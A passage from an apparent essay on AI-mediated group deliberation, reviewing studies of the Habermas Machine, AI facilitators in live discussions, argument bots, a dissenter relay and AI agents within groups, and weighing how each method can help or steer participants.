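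An explicit rule makes this value judgement visible. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that formal aggregation tools impose a particular account of representation but also make the process easier to interpret. Tessler and colleagues describe the aggregation rule as a "transparent lever" that an organiser could adjust to give minorities more weight. Anyone with the predicted scores can also apply a different rule to them. If A, B and C each win under some reasonable rule, the residents should know that before anyone tells the council that the group supports A.

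This openness covers only the counting. An organiser can publish the Schulze method in full while the model's reasons for writing those 16 drafts, or for predicting that Carla would give A a 7, remain unclear. The organiser also gains the power to pick the winner by choosing the rule after seeing the scores. To prevent this, the organiser should announce the rule before collecting any opinions, and let each member see the scores the model has predicted for them while there is still time to correct them.

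## Asking participants to confirm or correct the statement

Before a draft wins the election, each participant has only written a short answer and ranked a few drafts. The critique round is their main chance to tell the model that it has misunderstood them.

### One critique round

Suppose the winning draft for the five residents is "Most of us want to lower the voting age to 16, because young people pay tax and will live longest with today's decisions. Some of us have doubts." Each resident reads it and comments in private. Amira is happy with it. Carla writes that she supports the change only if schools first teach how government works. Dev objects that "doubts" is too weak and that the draft leaves out his reason.

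In the Habermas Machine, the model then receives the original answers, the winning draft and the comments, and writes new candidate statements. The reward model again predicts each resident's ranking, this time from both their answer and their comment, and the same voting rule picks which of the new statements residents see. Residents rank these, then choose between the best revised statement and the draft they criticised. In the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, the whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

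Residents do not see one another's comments, and the process has no step for telling Carla what happened to hers. If the revised draft still leaves out her condition, she can't tell whether the model overlooked it or whether a version that included it lost the simulated election. An IETF chair would owe her an explanation. A model could easily write one for every comment, though its explanation of its wording might be wrong. She also cannot change the wording herself, as a Quaker meeting can.

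Because the researchers stopped after one critique round, nobody could criticise the revised statement. Members who disliked it could only vote for the earlier one. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a longer version in which AI agents stand in for lawmakers. Over five rounds, a mediator model proposes statements and keeps all earlier feedback, so each agent can check whether a new draft deals with its previous concerns. Researchers can measure whether representation improves from one round to the next. But the simulated lawmakers have fixed positions and never get tired, so the simulation cannot show how many rounds people would put up with, or whether the last person to object was satisfied or just gave up.

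### Whether critiques improve the statement

Tessler and colleagues compared statements from before and after the critiques in three sets of experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. Participants preferred the revised statement in 68%, 64% and 66% of comparisons. They preferred the earlier draft about a third of the time, which is a good reason to keep it as an option when the group votes.

Participants could have preferred the revised statement mainly because they had put effort into writing critiques, since people tend to value something more after working for it (effort justification). To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that never received them. Participants ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher, even after the researchers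 adjusted for length. Effort may still explain part of the original preference, but the content of the critiques clearly made a difference.

A person can prefer one draft over another without accepting either. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), which describes several platforms for consulting large groups, notes that pairwise choices cannot distinguish a person who agrees with every option from one who disagrees with every option. Elsa might prefer the revised statement but reject both versions. An organiser has to ask her separately whether she agrees, as Tessler and colleagues did with their participants by also collecting ratings.

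### Extra weight for the minority

The critiques also changed whose views the statements reflected. To measure this, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between clear disagreement and clear agreement with the proposal. They then estimated which mixture of minority and majority opinions best explained each statement's position. For example, if the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's are at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

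The minority's weight in the first statement was 0.29, which matched its average share of the group. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, which works out to about 1.4 times as much weight for each minority member as for each majority member.

The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true weight after critiques could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.42. An opinion's place on the line also explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed with the proposal. The measure covers positions but not reasons, so a statement could move towards Dev and Elsa without including either of their arguments.

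Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. Participants cause this shift by objecting, but the model's training determines how far an objection moves the text. The extra weight given to the minority is therefore partly the model's influence, even though it begins with what participants wrote.

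Whether it is undue depends on what the statement is for. If the town council wants to know how opinion divides, 0.36 overstates the minority. But a group seeking consensus needs a text that nearly everyone can accept, and members who already accept it don't need further concessions. The IETF also judges an objection by whether anyone has answered it, not by how many people share it.

The majority does not seem to have minded the revised statement much. Even if every minority member preferred it, about half of the majority must have preferred it too for the overall figure to reach 64% to 68%. This calculation is approximate because the two results do not cover exactly the same discussions.

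A more serious problem is that the extra weight may go to those who complain most effectively. The draft misrepresented both Carla and Dev. If Dev had written a long protest and Carla had written "fine", the revision would probably have helped only him. Minorities gained on average, but this doesn't show that the people whom the first draft treated worst gained the most. Stopping after one critique round also means that Amira and Ben can't comment on the changes the model made to satisfy the first draft's critics.

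For a group looking for common ground, the rise still seems more like a correction than an abuse, as long as the statement also reports the numbers. If the council can read that three residents are in favour and two against, giving the two a few more words will not mislead it about which side has the majority. A second critique round would let Amira and Ben object if they thought the concession went too far.

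### What a "yes" can hide

Participants' approval is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the first draft influences how they respond. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number on a wheel of fortune and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This effect is called anchoring. A draft is a more reasonable starting point than a random number, but it can still limit what people think about. If the draft is about tax, the residents will probably comment on tax. The assistant's suggestions limited Bhat and colleagues' writers in the same way.

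*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* recommends showing people several options to avoid anchoring them on a single recommendation. The Habermas Machine does this by asking members to rank several drafts. However, one model writes all the drafts from the same answers, so the drafts may share a framing. Members then comment only on the winning draft.

People may also approve a text out of deference to the group. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Private critiques should therefore help, but they don't remove the pressure entirely, because Elsa can still see that she is outnumbered when a draft begins "Most of us".

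Amira and Ben, who are in the majority, have a different weakness as checkers and may not notice that a draft leans their way. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. If so, Dev and Elsa have to do nearly all the correcting, and in a group with no dissenters, there may be nobody who notices the bias.

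Fatigue is harder to demonstrate. Röttger and colleagues' participants rarely edited the model's paragraph, and few HABERMOLT users revised an opinion their agent had submitted, but they may have been satisfied with the text rather than tired. Habermas Machine participants discussed three questions in about an hour. A group that has to check a twenty-page plan in the evening is more likely to approve it just to finish.

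If a statement is vague, people can read it carefully and sincerely approve it without agreeing with one another. Suppose the statement is that young people need better teaching about government before any change to the voting age. Carla could read it as a first step towards votes at 16, Dev as a reason to wait, and Elsa as a comment on schools. An organiser can check whether they agree on a policy, and not only on the wording, by asking each of them what the council should do next year if it accepts the statement.

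Participants also can't compare the statement with most of the alternatives, because the Habermas Machine discards most of its drafts before they vote. A yes therefore means at most that the statement was acceptable among the few on offer. The system could easily show participants the rejected drafts, or at least the one it predicted the least satisfied participant would like best.

Finally, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair discussion, or as a record of "settled disagreement", without agreeing with everything in it. In a third of cases, participants said their original opinion expressed their view better than the final group statement. Presentation can also affect how well represented people feel. Chen and colleagues, also cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, found that participants felt better represented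 when they read comments similar to their own view first and different ones later.

### Responses other than approval

How much participants can conceal or reveal depends on the responses they are offered. Suppose the other four residents accept the sentence about schools, but Elsa thinks it implies that the voting age will eventually change.

| Response | What Elsa does | What the council learns | Main weakness |
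|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts the sentence | All five agree | It hides her reluctance |
| Edit | Adds that the voting age should stay at 18 | Whatever wording the group finally accepts | The other four may reject her change |
| Stand aside | Disagrees but lets the others go ahead | Four agree and one does not | Her reason may go unrecorded |
| Block | Stops the statement | Nothing until the group resolves her objection | One person can hold up everyone else |
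| Attach a dissent | Lets the statement go ahead with her reason beneath it | Four agree, and why the fifth does not | The group has less reason to accommodate her |

For a consultation, attaching a dissent to the statement is probably the best default. It places little burden on the other residents and gives the council information that a simple yes would hide. When an agreement will bind the people who sign it, they also need to be able to refuse it. For Begin and Sadat, a footnote recording their objections would have been a poor substitute for that power. But a right to block gives the most power to whoever is most willing to use it, which is why Quakers and the IETF both restrain lone objectors.

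Editing gives participants direct control of the words, but it becomes unworkable when many people change the same sentence. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. This might remove obvious mistakes, and participants would know whom to complain to. It would also add another person's influence, so the group should be able to see the changes.

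The same paper proposes a "side-deliberation" in which participants challenge factual claims, as users of the social network X do in Community Notes. An AI could help them find sources or combine dissenting notes, and a voting rule could then select notes with broad support to show the group. That makes sense for factual corrections, but it would be a mistake to treat Elsa's dissent the same way, because a minority's objection may never win broad support. Her dissent should also appear in her own words, because the model could soften it, as it might the main statement.

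### Checking a statement for a thousand people

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote an average of 65 words each. Anyone comparing a statement with the five opinions behind it would have to read about 325 words. With a thousand participants, they would have to read about 65,000 words, the length of a short novel.

In a large group, participants also lose the simplest way to check that a statement is accurate, which is to look for their own reason in it. In a group of five, Dev can object if his reason is missing. But a 130-word statement for a thousand people has to leave out most of their reasons, so a missing reason no longer indicates a mistake. Tessler and colleagues also raise the possibility that a statement could rest on opinions the model invented. No resident could detect this alone, because an unfamiliar opinion might be someone else's.

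They connect the problem with research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI on work too large or difficult to check unaided. One method is to have a model criticise another model's output. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they had this kind of help. Another method is to divide the work into parts small enough for a person to check. Wu and colleagues (2021) used this to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

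The proposal to seat 1,000 residents at 100 tables and then merge the tables' statements in 10 clusters applies the second method to deliberation. Each merge has only ten inputs. The opinions at one table would total about 650 words, and ten statements of the Habermas Machine's usual length would total about 1,260. A resident could therefore check the merge at their table, the merge in their cluster and the final merge by reading a little over 3,000 words. Tessler and colleagues present the proposal as an idea that still needs testing.

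The plan involves 111 merges, and errors can build up across the layers. If a reason held by a few residents at one table has a 90% chance of surviving each of three merges, it has a 73% chance of reaching the final statement (0.9³ = 0.729). If the chance per merge is 80%, the overall chance falls to 51%. The same model would carry out every merge, so any tendency it has to soften demands would push the text in the same direction each time.

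Layers can also distort the balance of opinion, even if all the text is accurate. If every merge passed on only the majority's position, a proposal could win with the support of six of the ten residents at a table, at six of the ten tables in a cluster, in six of the ten clusters. That is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents out of 1,000, and the other 784 could all be opposed. The Habermas Machine would not normally be this extreme, because it gives minorities some weight in each statement, but seating would still matter. A view shared by four people at every table might never dominate a statement, whereas the same 400 people at 40 tables of their own would produce 40 statements in its favour.

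The organiser can guard against this by having each table report how many residents support its statement and attach any dissents. The next merge then does not have to treat a six-to-four majority as the table's unanimous opinion. The counts also prevent a table of three people from having as much influence as a full one. Somebody must still decide who can object to a cluster's statement. If all 100 residents can, the model has 100 critiques to combine. If each table sends a delegate instead, the delegates can leave out their neighbours' reasons too.

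An earlier platform, Psi, uses layers without repeatedly rewriting the text. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes small groups that start by discussing different perspectives and voting on them, with fewer perspectives each round until all the groups are considering the same few. As in a sports tournament, a good contender may be eliminated early, in this case because an idea went to an unsympathetic group. But people's votes decide which ideas survive, and they can see what they are voting on.

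Remesh, another platform in the same work, restores some of the individual's ability to check. Each participant sees a selection of perspectives representing the range of views, plus their own, with the percentage of participants who agree with each. The percentages are inexact because the system infers some of the votes. In a layered deliberation, figures like these would help Dev tell whether his reason disappeared because few people shared it or because a merge dropped it.

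### Checking during the discussion

Organisers can also ask for corrections during the discussion. *Beyond Moderation* (Alia Braley and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Dynamic Deliberation on a platform developed at Stanford and MIT. Participants rated a political question from 0 to 100 and wrote comments of up to 280 characters. As on Polis, they could vote on one another's comments but not reply to them. After the first of two rounds, a model wrote a consensus statement for participants to vote on and proposed a narrower question for the second, chosen to extend the emerging agreement. Comparison groups continued with the original question.

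The AI-facilitated conversations were more nuanced, and participants preferred both the conversations and their results. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily that AI facilitation can help large groups produce better results (*HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025). The government of Washington, D.C., used the platform in July 2025 for a public session on its own use of AI.

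It is difficult to tell which part of the method helped, because the comparison groups had no new question, and people may say more varied things when given something new to discuss. A fairer comparison would give other groups a follow-up question written by a person, or chosen without regard to agreement. The model's question also influences the group in a way that the vote on its statement does not check, since participants could reject the statement but not the topic of the next round. A model that keeps returning to points of agreement leaves less time for the main dispute. The divorce mediator Greatbatch and Dingwall described steered Paul and Hazel in much this way, by choosing which possibilities to explore.

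Pei and two other members of the team later argued, in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, that AI supports deliberation when it finds agreement among statements people have written, but risks replacing deliberation when it generates consensus statements. Dynamic Deliberation generates such statements, though the vote between rounds reduces the risk. The vote would be a stronger safeguard if participants could also propose statements and choose the next question.

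Dembrane, a Dutch product, applies the same idea to face-to-face meetings. Participants talk in small groups and record on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations, identifies themes and produces an analysis that participants can challenge and refine before they leave. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), the company counts almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 conversations in two years, including work with Amsterdam and Vienna.

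The timing helps because people still remember what they said and can explain it to one another. A participant who receives a report weeks later may have forgotten the details, and the organiser may already have acted on it. But objecting aloud exposes people to the social pressure that private critiques avoid, and there may be little time left to read carefully. An organiser could keep the benefits of both approaches by letting people mark errors privately on their phones before anyone discusses the analysis. Consultation Guru adds that better analysis cannot make an unrepresentative group representative. If only parents of teenagers attend the meeting about the voting age, they may correct every sentence and still produce a statement that the rest of the town would not recognise.

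## Intervening in a live group discussion

An AI facilitator in a live chat influences people before they have a draft to correct. Its messages appear among the members' own, and anyone who dislikes one has only a moment to object before the conversation moves on. The facilitator must repeatedly choose whether to speak and what kind of message to send.

### When to speak and what to send

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) distinguishes agents that act only when someone summons them, agents that speak at fixed intervals, and agents that can step in on their own initiative. A group that summons its facilitator keeps control of it, but a member who is too shy to speak will probably not call for help either. A fixed schedule is predictable but can interrupt a good exchange. An agent that chooses when to step in can fit the conversation better, but it has the most discretion.

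*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) found that language models intervened too often and inconsistently in online discussions, and tended to offer encouragement when the situation was ambiguous. Facilitation experts who were also asked when to step in were cautious, and were more confident when they decided to stay out than when they decided to intervene. Much simpler classifiers, trained on existing examples of facilitation, could outperform the language models.

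Córdova and colleagues built some restraints into their system. Its instructions lower the score of any kind of message the facilitator has sent recently, and of all kinds when the discussion has just begun. If a participant writes something while the model is composing a message, the system discards that message and reassesses the conversation.

In the discussion about votes at 16, a facilitator could send messages like these:

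| Kind of message | Example | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Recap | "Amira and Ben support votes at 16, and Carla does if schools teach how government works first." | Which points the group remembers |
| Question | "What would 16-year-olds need to know before they vote?" | What the group discusses next |
| Nudge | "Elsa, we haven't heard from you yet." | Who contributes |
| Counterargument | "You seem close to agreeing. But wouldn't some parents in effect get a second vote?" | Which reasons the group considers |

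A nudge mainly affects the process of a discussion, meaning who speaks, when and for how long. A counterargument adds content, such as a fact, a reason or a proposal. Recaps and questions can do both. The question in the table turns the discussion towards Carla's condition and away from Elsa's view that voting belongs with the other duties of an adult, even though the question itself contains no claim.

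Help with process can still change the result, as the turn-taking rule did in one of the Yale votes. But the students supplied any reasons that changed people's minds, so this influence is easier to defend than a moderator's own arguments. The facilitator also has to offer this help evenly. If it nudges Dev and Elsa whenever they go quiet but never Ben, it is steering the group, even if it never comments on the voting age.

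### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* suggests that a facilitator can steer a group even when its instructions limit it to helping with process. In November 2025, Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran two experiments in which 879 participants, in groups of three, helped decide how to divide $7,200 among nine real charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more say in the final payout, so members had a reason to converge.

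The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Each had only a short instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. One version summarised the discussion. The other watched for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and responded mostly with questions. Both had instructions to stay neutral, introduce no ideas and keep quiet if unsure. Every group also had one round without a facilitator.

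| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement, on a 100-point scale | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood", from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Participants' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Facilitator's messages per discussion | 0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Inequality of speaking (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
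| Change in the Global Fund for Women's share, in percentage points | n/a | −3.8 | −5.5 |

Neither version significantly increased agreement. There was little room for an increase, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator already ended in complete agreement.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, especially if they cared how the money was divided. When asked why, they said the summaries gave structure and the questions made them think, and many said the facilitator had included everyone. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participants contributed no more equally than before. The illusion seems to have been limited to these later explanations, since people who rated a discussion just after it ended felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. Message counts also don't fully measure inclusion, since someone who speaks once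 may reasonably feel included if the facilitator takes up their point.

In the first experiment, participants liked Claude Haiku least, although it wrote far less than Gemini or GPT-5 mini and its groups wrote slightly more than the others. Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per five-minute discussion, while its three participants together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words, and its participants wrote 100. A developer who trains a facilitator on such preferences could end up with one that crowds out the people it is supposed to help.

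The Global Fund for Women's share changed more than any other charity's, falling by up to 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would get in an equal three-way split. The researchers attribute this to recaps, which they say turn unusual proposals into anchors. One member suggests an extreme split, the facilitator repeats it with exact numbers, and the others then adjust those numbers instead of starting from their own. Repetition can also make a proposal seem more established than it is.

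One group had to choose between two animal charities and a charity for orphans. One participant had given everything to the animals but was happy to change, and another had set aside 20% for the orphans. In five messages in a row, the facilitator mentioned giving 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, and the group adopted that split. The facilitator also asked whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans. All three participants had favoured animals from the start, so they might have reached the same result without the facilitator.

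The transcripts give the explanation some support. Facilitators often restated participants' numbers, and the largest shifts affected the charities whose allocations varied most between participants. But recaps are unlikely to be the only cause. The questioning facilitator, which wasn't meant to summarise, reduced the women's charity's share more than the summarising one did. Repeating outliers would lower a charity's share only if most of the repeated proposals were low. Some models also did more than recap. For example, GPT-5 mini opened one discussion by offering three possible splits, and the first participant to answer picked one.

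The researchers designed the experiments to test for changes in agreement and planned the analysis of preferences in advance. They treat the findings on steering and on the course of conversations as exploratory because they did not choose the sample size to test them. The second experiment had nine charities and two facilitators, which gave 18 chances to find a shift. The result for the women's charity (*p* < 0.001) would survive a correction for 18 tests, but it is less certain than it looks if the test treated members of the same group as independent. A new experiment that predicted the direction of the shift beforehand would give much better evidence of its size.

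### Choosing the best candidate

The experiment by Córdova and colleagues had a more encouraging result, on a task with a right answer. In it, 138 groups compared three candidates for a professorship on ten criteria, such as teaching and funding. Each rating was average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone could see the ratings on four criteria, and each member also had the ratings on two others. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile.

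Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. But only one of A's four was visible to everyone, and each member's initial information pointed to a different candidate. Groups tend to fail at such tasks because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose A. With a facilitator that addressed the whole group, 26 of 46 did, and the number was the same when each member had a private facilitator instead. The experiment was small, so the true benefit could be slight or very large.

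Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about candidate A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Private facilitators did not clearly increase such sharing, but their groups repeated public facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they discussed. Both kinds of facilitator made groups much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Since only a unanimous vote for A counted as correct, some of the improvement may have come from winning over the last member rather than discovering the answer.

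The facilitator had two advantages, although it did not have the ratings. The shared version had information on which member knew about which criteria, so it could ask the right person about teaching. Its instructions for recaps also included an example that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was how participants were supposed to choose. Once members had shared enough facts, an accurate recap could nearly reveal the answer, even though the instructions did not favour any candidate in advance. A facilitator at an ordinary meeting will rarely know what information each member has not shared, or have such a simple rule for comparing the options.

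Facilitation may not help even when the task has a right answer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message prompting members to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o got the least engaged members to contribute more, and groups shared more information, but neither the human nor the model significantly changed the final choice. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their system did better because it targeted three known problems: too much information, silent members and hasty agreement. The system also had information about which members held which facts, which may have helped.

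### Why a facilitator can help one group and steer another

The hiring groups shared a goal but lacked some of the facts, so drawing out a silent member can complete the evidence on a candidate. Members of the charity groups all had the same facts but cared about different things, and drawing someone out can't show whether protecting oceans matters more than helping orphans. The charity groups also agreed so readily on their own that a facilitator could do little to increase agreement.

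A facilitator's recaps have different effects in the two tasks. Repeating that candidate A is exceptional at teaching helps with process, because that fact bears on the answer however often anyone mentions it. Repeating that somebody proposed giving the orphans nothing is also accurate, but it influences content by making one person's preference more prominent without adding a reason for it.

The standards for judging influence also differ between the experiments. In the hiring task, anything that moved a group towards A counted as an improvement, even if members were only following the facilitator's tally. The charity task had no correct split, so any consistent shift looked like steering. The two facilitators may therefore have influenced people in more similar ways than the main results suggest.

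Many public questions combine both kinds of task. Evidence could help the five residents find out whether 16-year-olds vote as their parents do, and a facilitator would be useful if it got Dev to share what he knew. But evidence can't settle whether Elsa is right that voting belongs with the duties of an adult. On that part of the question, the facilitator should be more careful with recaps. It could ask everyone to write down a position before it summarises any, then present them all together instead of repeating the one that seems closest to winning. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

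### Adding arguments that nobody has made

A group of like-minded people may discuss an issue at length and still miss the best arguments against its view. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a bot that supplies missing arguments. In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK, groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments, picked one that nobody had mentioned, and asked whether the group had considered it.

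When the bot appeared as a moderator, participants' own messages contained about 8–13% more distinct arguments than those of groups without it. In the first experiment, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. The bot introduced three arguments and the groups gained one or two, so participants may simply have adopted its arguments. The bot could also have prompted them to think of new ones, but the totals don't distinguish between these effects.

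The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, it made people feel that the discussion was less representative and gave members less opportunity to contribute. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments sometimes interrupted the exchange, and that people with fringe opinions may not have found their views on its list. Labelling the bot as AI did not significantly change how many arguments people used.

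This bot openly influences content, but the organiser can inspect most of that influence in advance. The researchers compiled the list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society, and instructed the model to choose at random among the missing ones. An organiser could publish such a list and invite objections to it. This isn't possible with a model that invents counterarguments during the discussion, though such a model can respond more closely to what people have just said.

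A small pilot suggests that when a group already leans one way, introducing missing arguments may be more useful than searching for agreement. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 students in four groups discuss two Dutch climate policies. Each group discussed one policy with each of two AI facilitators. One facilitator summarised the conversation, looked for common ground and suggested compromises. The other introduced a missing point of view, based on a national survey, and argued for it with evidence. With the first facilitator, two of the four groups moved further towards the view they already favoured. With the second, most groups became more moderate. Xia and colleagues present these results only as a description, since four groups are too few to establish a difference. Moderation is also not always an improvement, because a group may have had good reasons for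 its original view.

### Speaking for a dissenter

Sometimes a member has the argument the group is missing but is afraid to make it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested letting an AI speak on that person's behalf. The study assigned 96 people in South Korea to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to make business decisions such as whom to promote. The instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the bold one. The seniors would later decide whether the junior deserved a bonus.

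Every group made one decision without AI. For another decision, half of the groups had an AI that posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. The other half had the same AI, but the junior member could also send it a private message, which the AI paraphrased and posted as its own. This was meant to let juniors disagree safely, because the seniors could not tell which of the AI's posts came from the junior.

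| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay backfired. Some seniors ignored the posts because they came from an AI, and juniors then had to watch the group dismiss their opinions, which they could not defend without revealing whose they were. One junior thought the AI had made an idea sound too formal, and another found it hard to make a point in time because the AI spoke only every eight messages. Juniors typed more with the relay, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the AI made only its own arguments instead of relaying a junior's, juniors did not feel that its failures were theirs, and its dissent made disagreement seem more normal.

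Groups still followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so a more pleasant discussion did not give juniors much more power. Only 12 juniors used the relay, and the roles were artificial, so the size of the effects is uncertain. A basic problem with the design is that seniors sometimes discounted a colleague's view while believing it was the machine's. Labelling the message as an anonymous member's view would correct this, but in a group of four the others could easily guess who had sent it. It might be better to collect everyone's objections privately and show them together, so that no one is singled out for objecting.

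### Agents as members of the group

An AI can influence a group without having a special role. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants played a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape. Each player saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were before meeting a new partner. After 40 rounds, the researchers measured how far the group had converged on a shared description. Groups were either all human or 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% or 75% language-model agents.

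Having a few agents in the group helped people agree. When agents made up an eighth of the players, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in the all-human group. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less similar, because neither side fully adapted to the other. Agreement recovered when agents made up three-quarters of the players, but people were mostly adopting the agents' descriptions.

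When the agents were a third of the players, they influenced the group's words more than its ideas. Their contribution to the final vocabulary was 60.7%, on a measure that adjusts for their numbers and would give 50% if agents and people had equal influence per head. Their contribution to the underlying ideas was about six-tenths as large. When they made up half the group, they influenced the ideas more than the words. Groups led by people described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, whereas groups led by agents listed triangles and squares.

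Much of the agents' advantage came from being copies of one model. They began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so anyone moving from partner to partner kept meeting the same phrases. This is another case of correlated error, here within a single group. When the researchers used a weaker, less consistent model, its influence fell.

The result may not carry over directly to political discussion, because people have little reason to defend their description of a shape. The thresholds are also imprecise, since the experiment seems to have had only one group for each main proportion of agents. Still, a facilitator that writes several times as much as the members could supply their vocabulary in a similar way. If it keeps calling Carla's condition "civic readiness", the residents may adopt the phrase before noticing that it could also mean a test for voters.

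People partly resisted this influence. They were less willing to adopt a description when they thought their partner was an AI, except in the group where agents were three-quarters of the players. There they were more willing to, yet they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with few agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding which members are AI removes a useful defence. The healthcare bot's label had no such effect, perhaps because people can judge an argument on its merits more easily than they can notice where a word came from.

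## Changes in participants' opinions and how to trace their cause

Many participants in the Habermas Machine experiments changed their minds, and groups usually ended up less divided than they began. Participants may have changed their minds because they learned what the others thought and why, which is one purpose of deliberation, or because the machine's wording influenced them. These causes are hard to separate because participants never spoke to one another and learned about the group's opinions only through the machine's statements.

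### How far opinions converged

Participants rated how far they agreed with positions such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues defined group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous one scores 100.

In three sets of experiments, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points, or about eight on average. When one member of a group of five joins the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals a net gain of one member joining the majority in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, and rose similarly in the other two.

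When participants said which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own opinion in 66.6% of cases. But they reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30.1% of cases, and that it had not changed in 60.3%. So in at least a quarter of cases, people preferred the group's text without reporting any change of view. Some may have found it better written than their own, as many users of writing assistants do.

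To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to bring groups together, the researchers had another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rate one another's opinions without seeing any group statement. Agreement within these groups did not change, so exposure to other views alone can't explain the convergence. However, these groups also had no critique round, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning people to the two procedures at random. The groups that saw a statement might have converged because a single text connected different people's reasons, because they could criticise it, because it was presented as the group's view, or because its wording favoured one side.

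One result suggests that other members' opinions influenced participants. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected what the rest of the group had thought at the start. This is consistent with the statements conveying members' views to one another. However, people who were already moving towards the group's view may have endorsed the statement for that reason.

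In an exploratory analysis of their experiment with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's. The procedure itself, in which people write privately and then judge a shared text, therefore probably causes much of the convergence. But every group also read a machine-written statement, even in those rounds, so the machine's text may have contributed.

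To detect steering, researchers also have to look at which way opinions moved, because convergence shows only that participants moved closer together. A procedure could bring five people closer together whoever runs it, while the mediator's wording determines which position they move toward.

### Separate groups that moved the same way

The best evidence on the direction of opinion change comes from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK, who met for an hour in each of three weeks in 2023 and heard no experts. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether opinions moved in the same direction in groups that had never met. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

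| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

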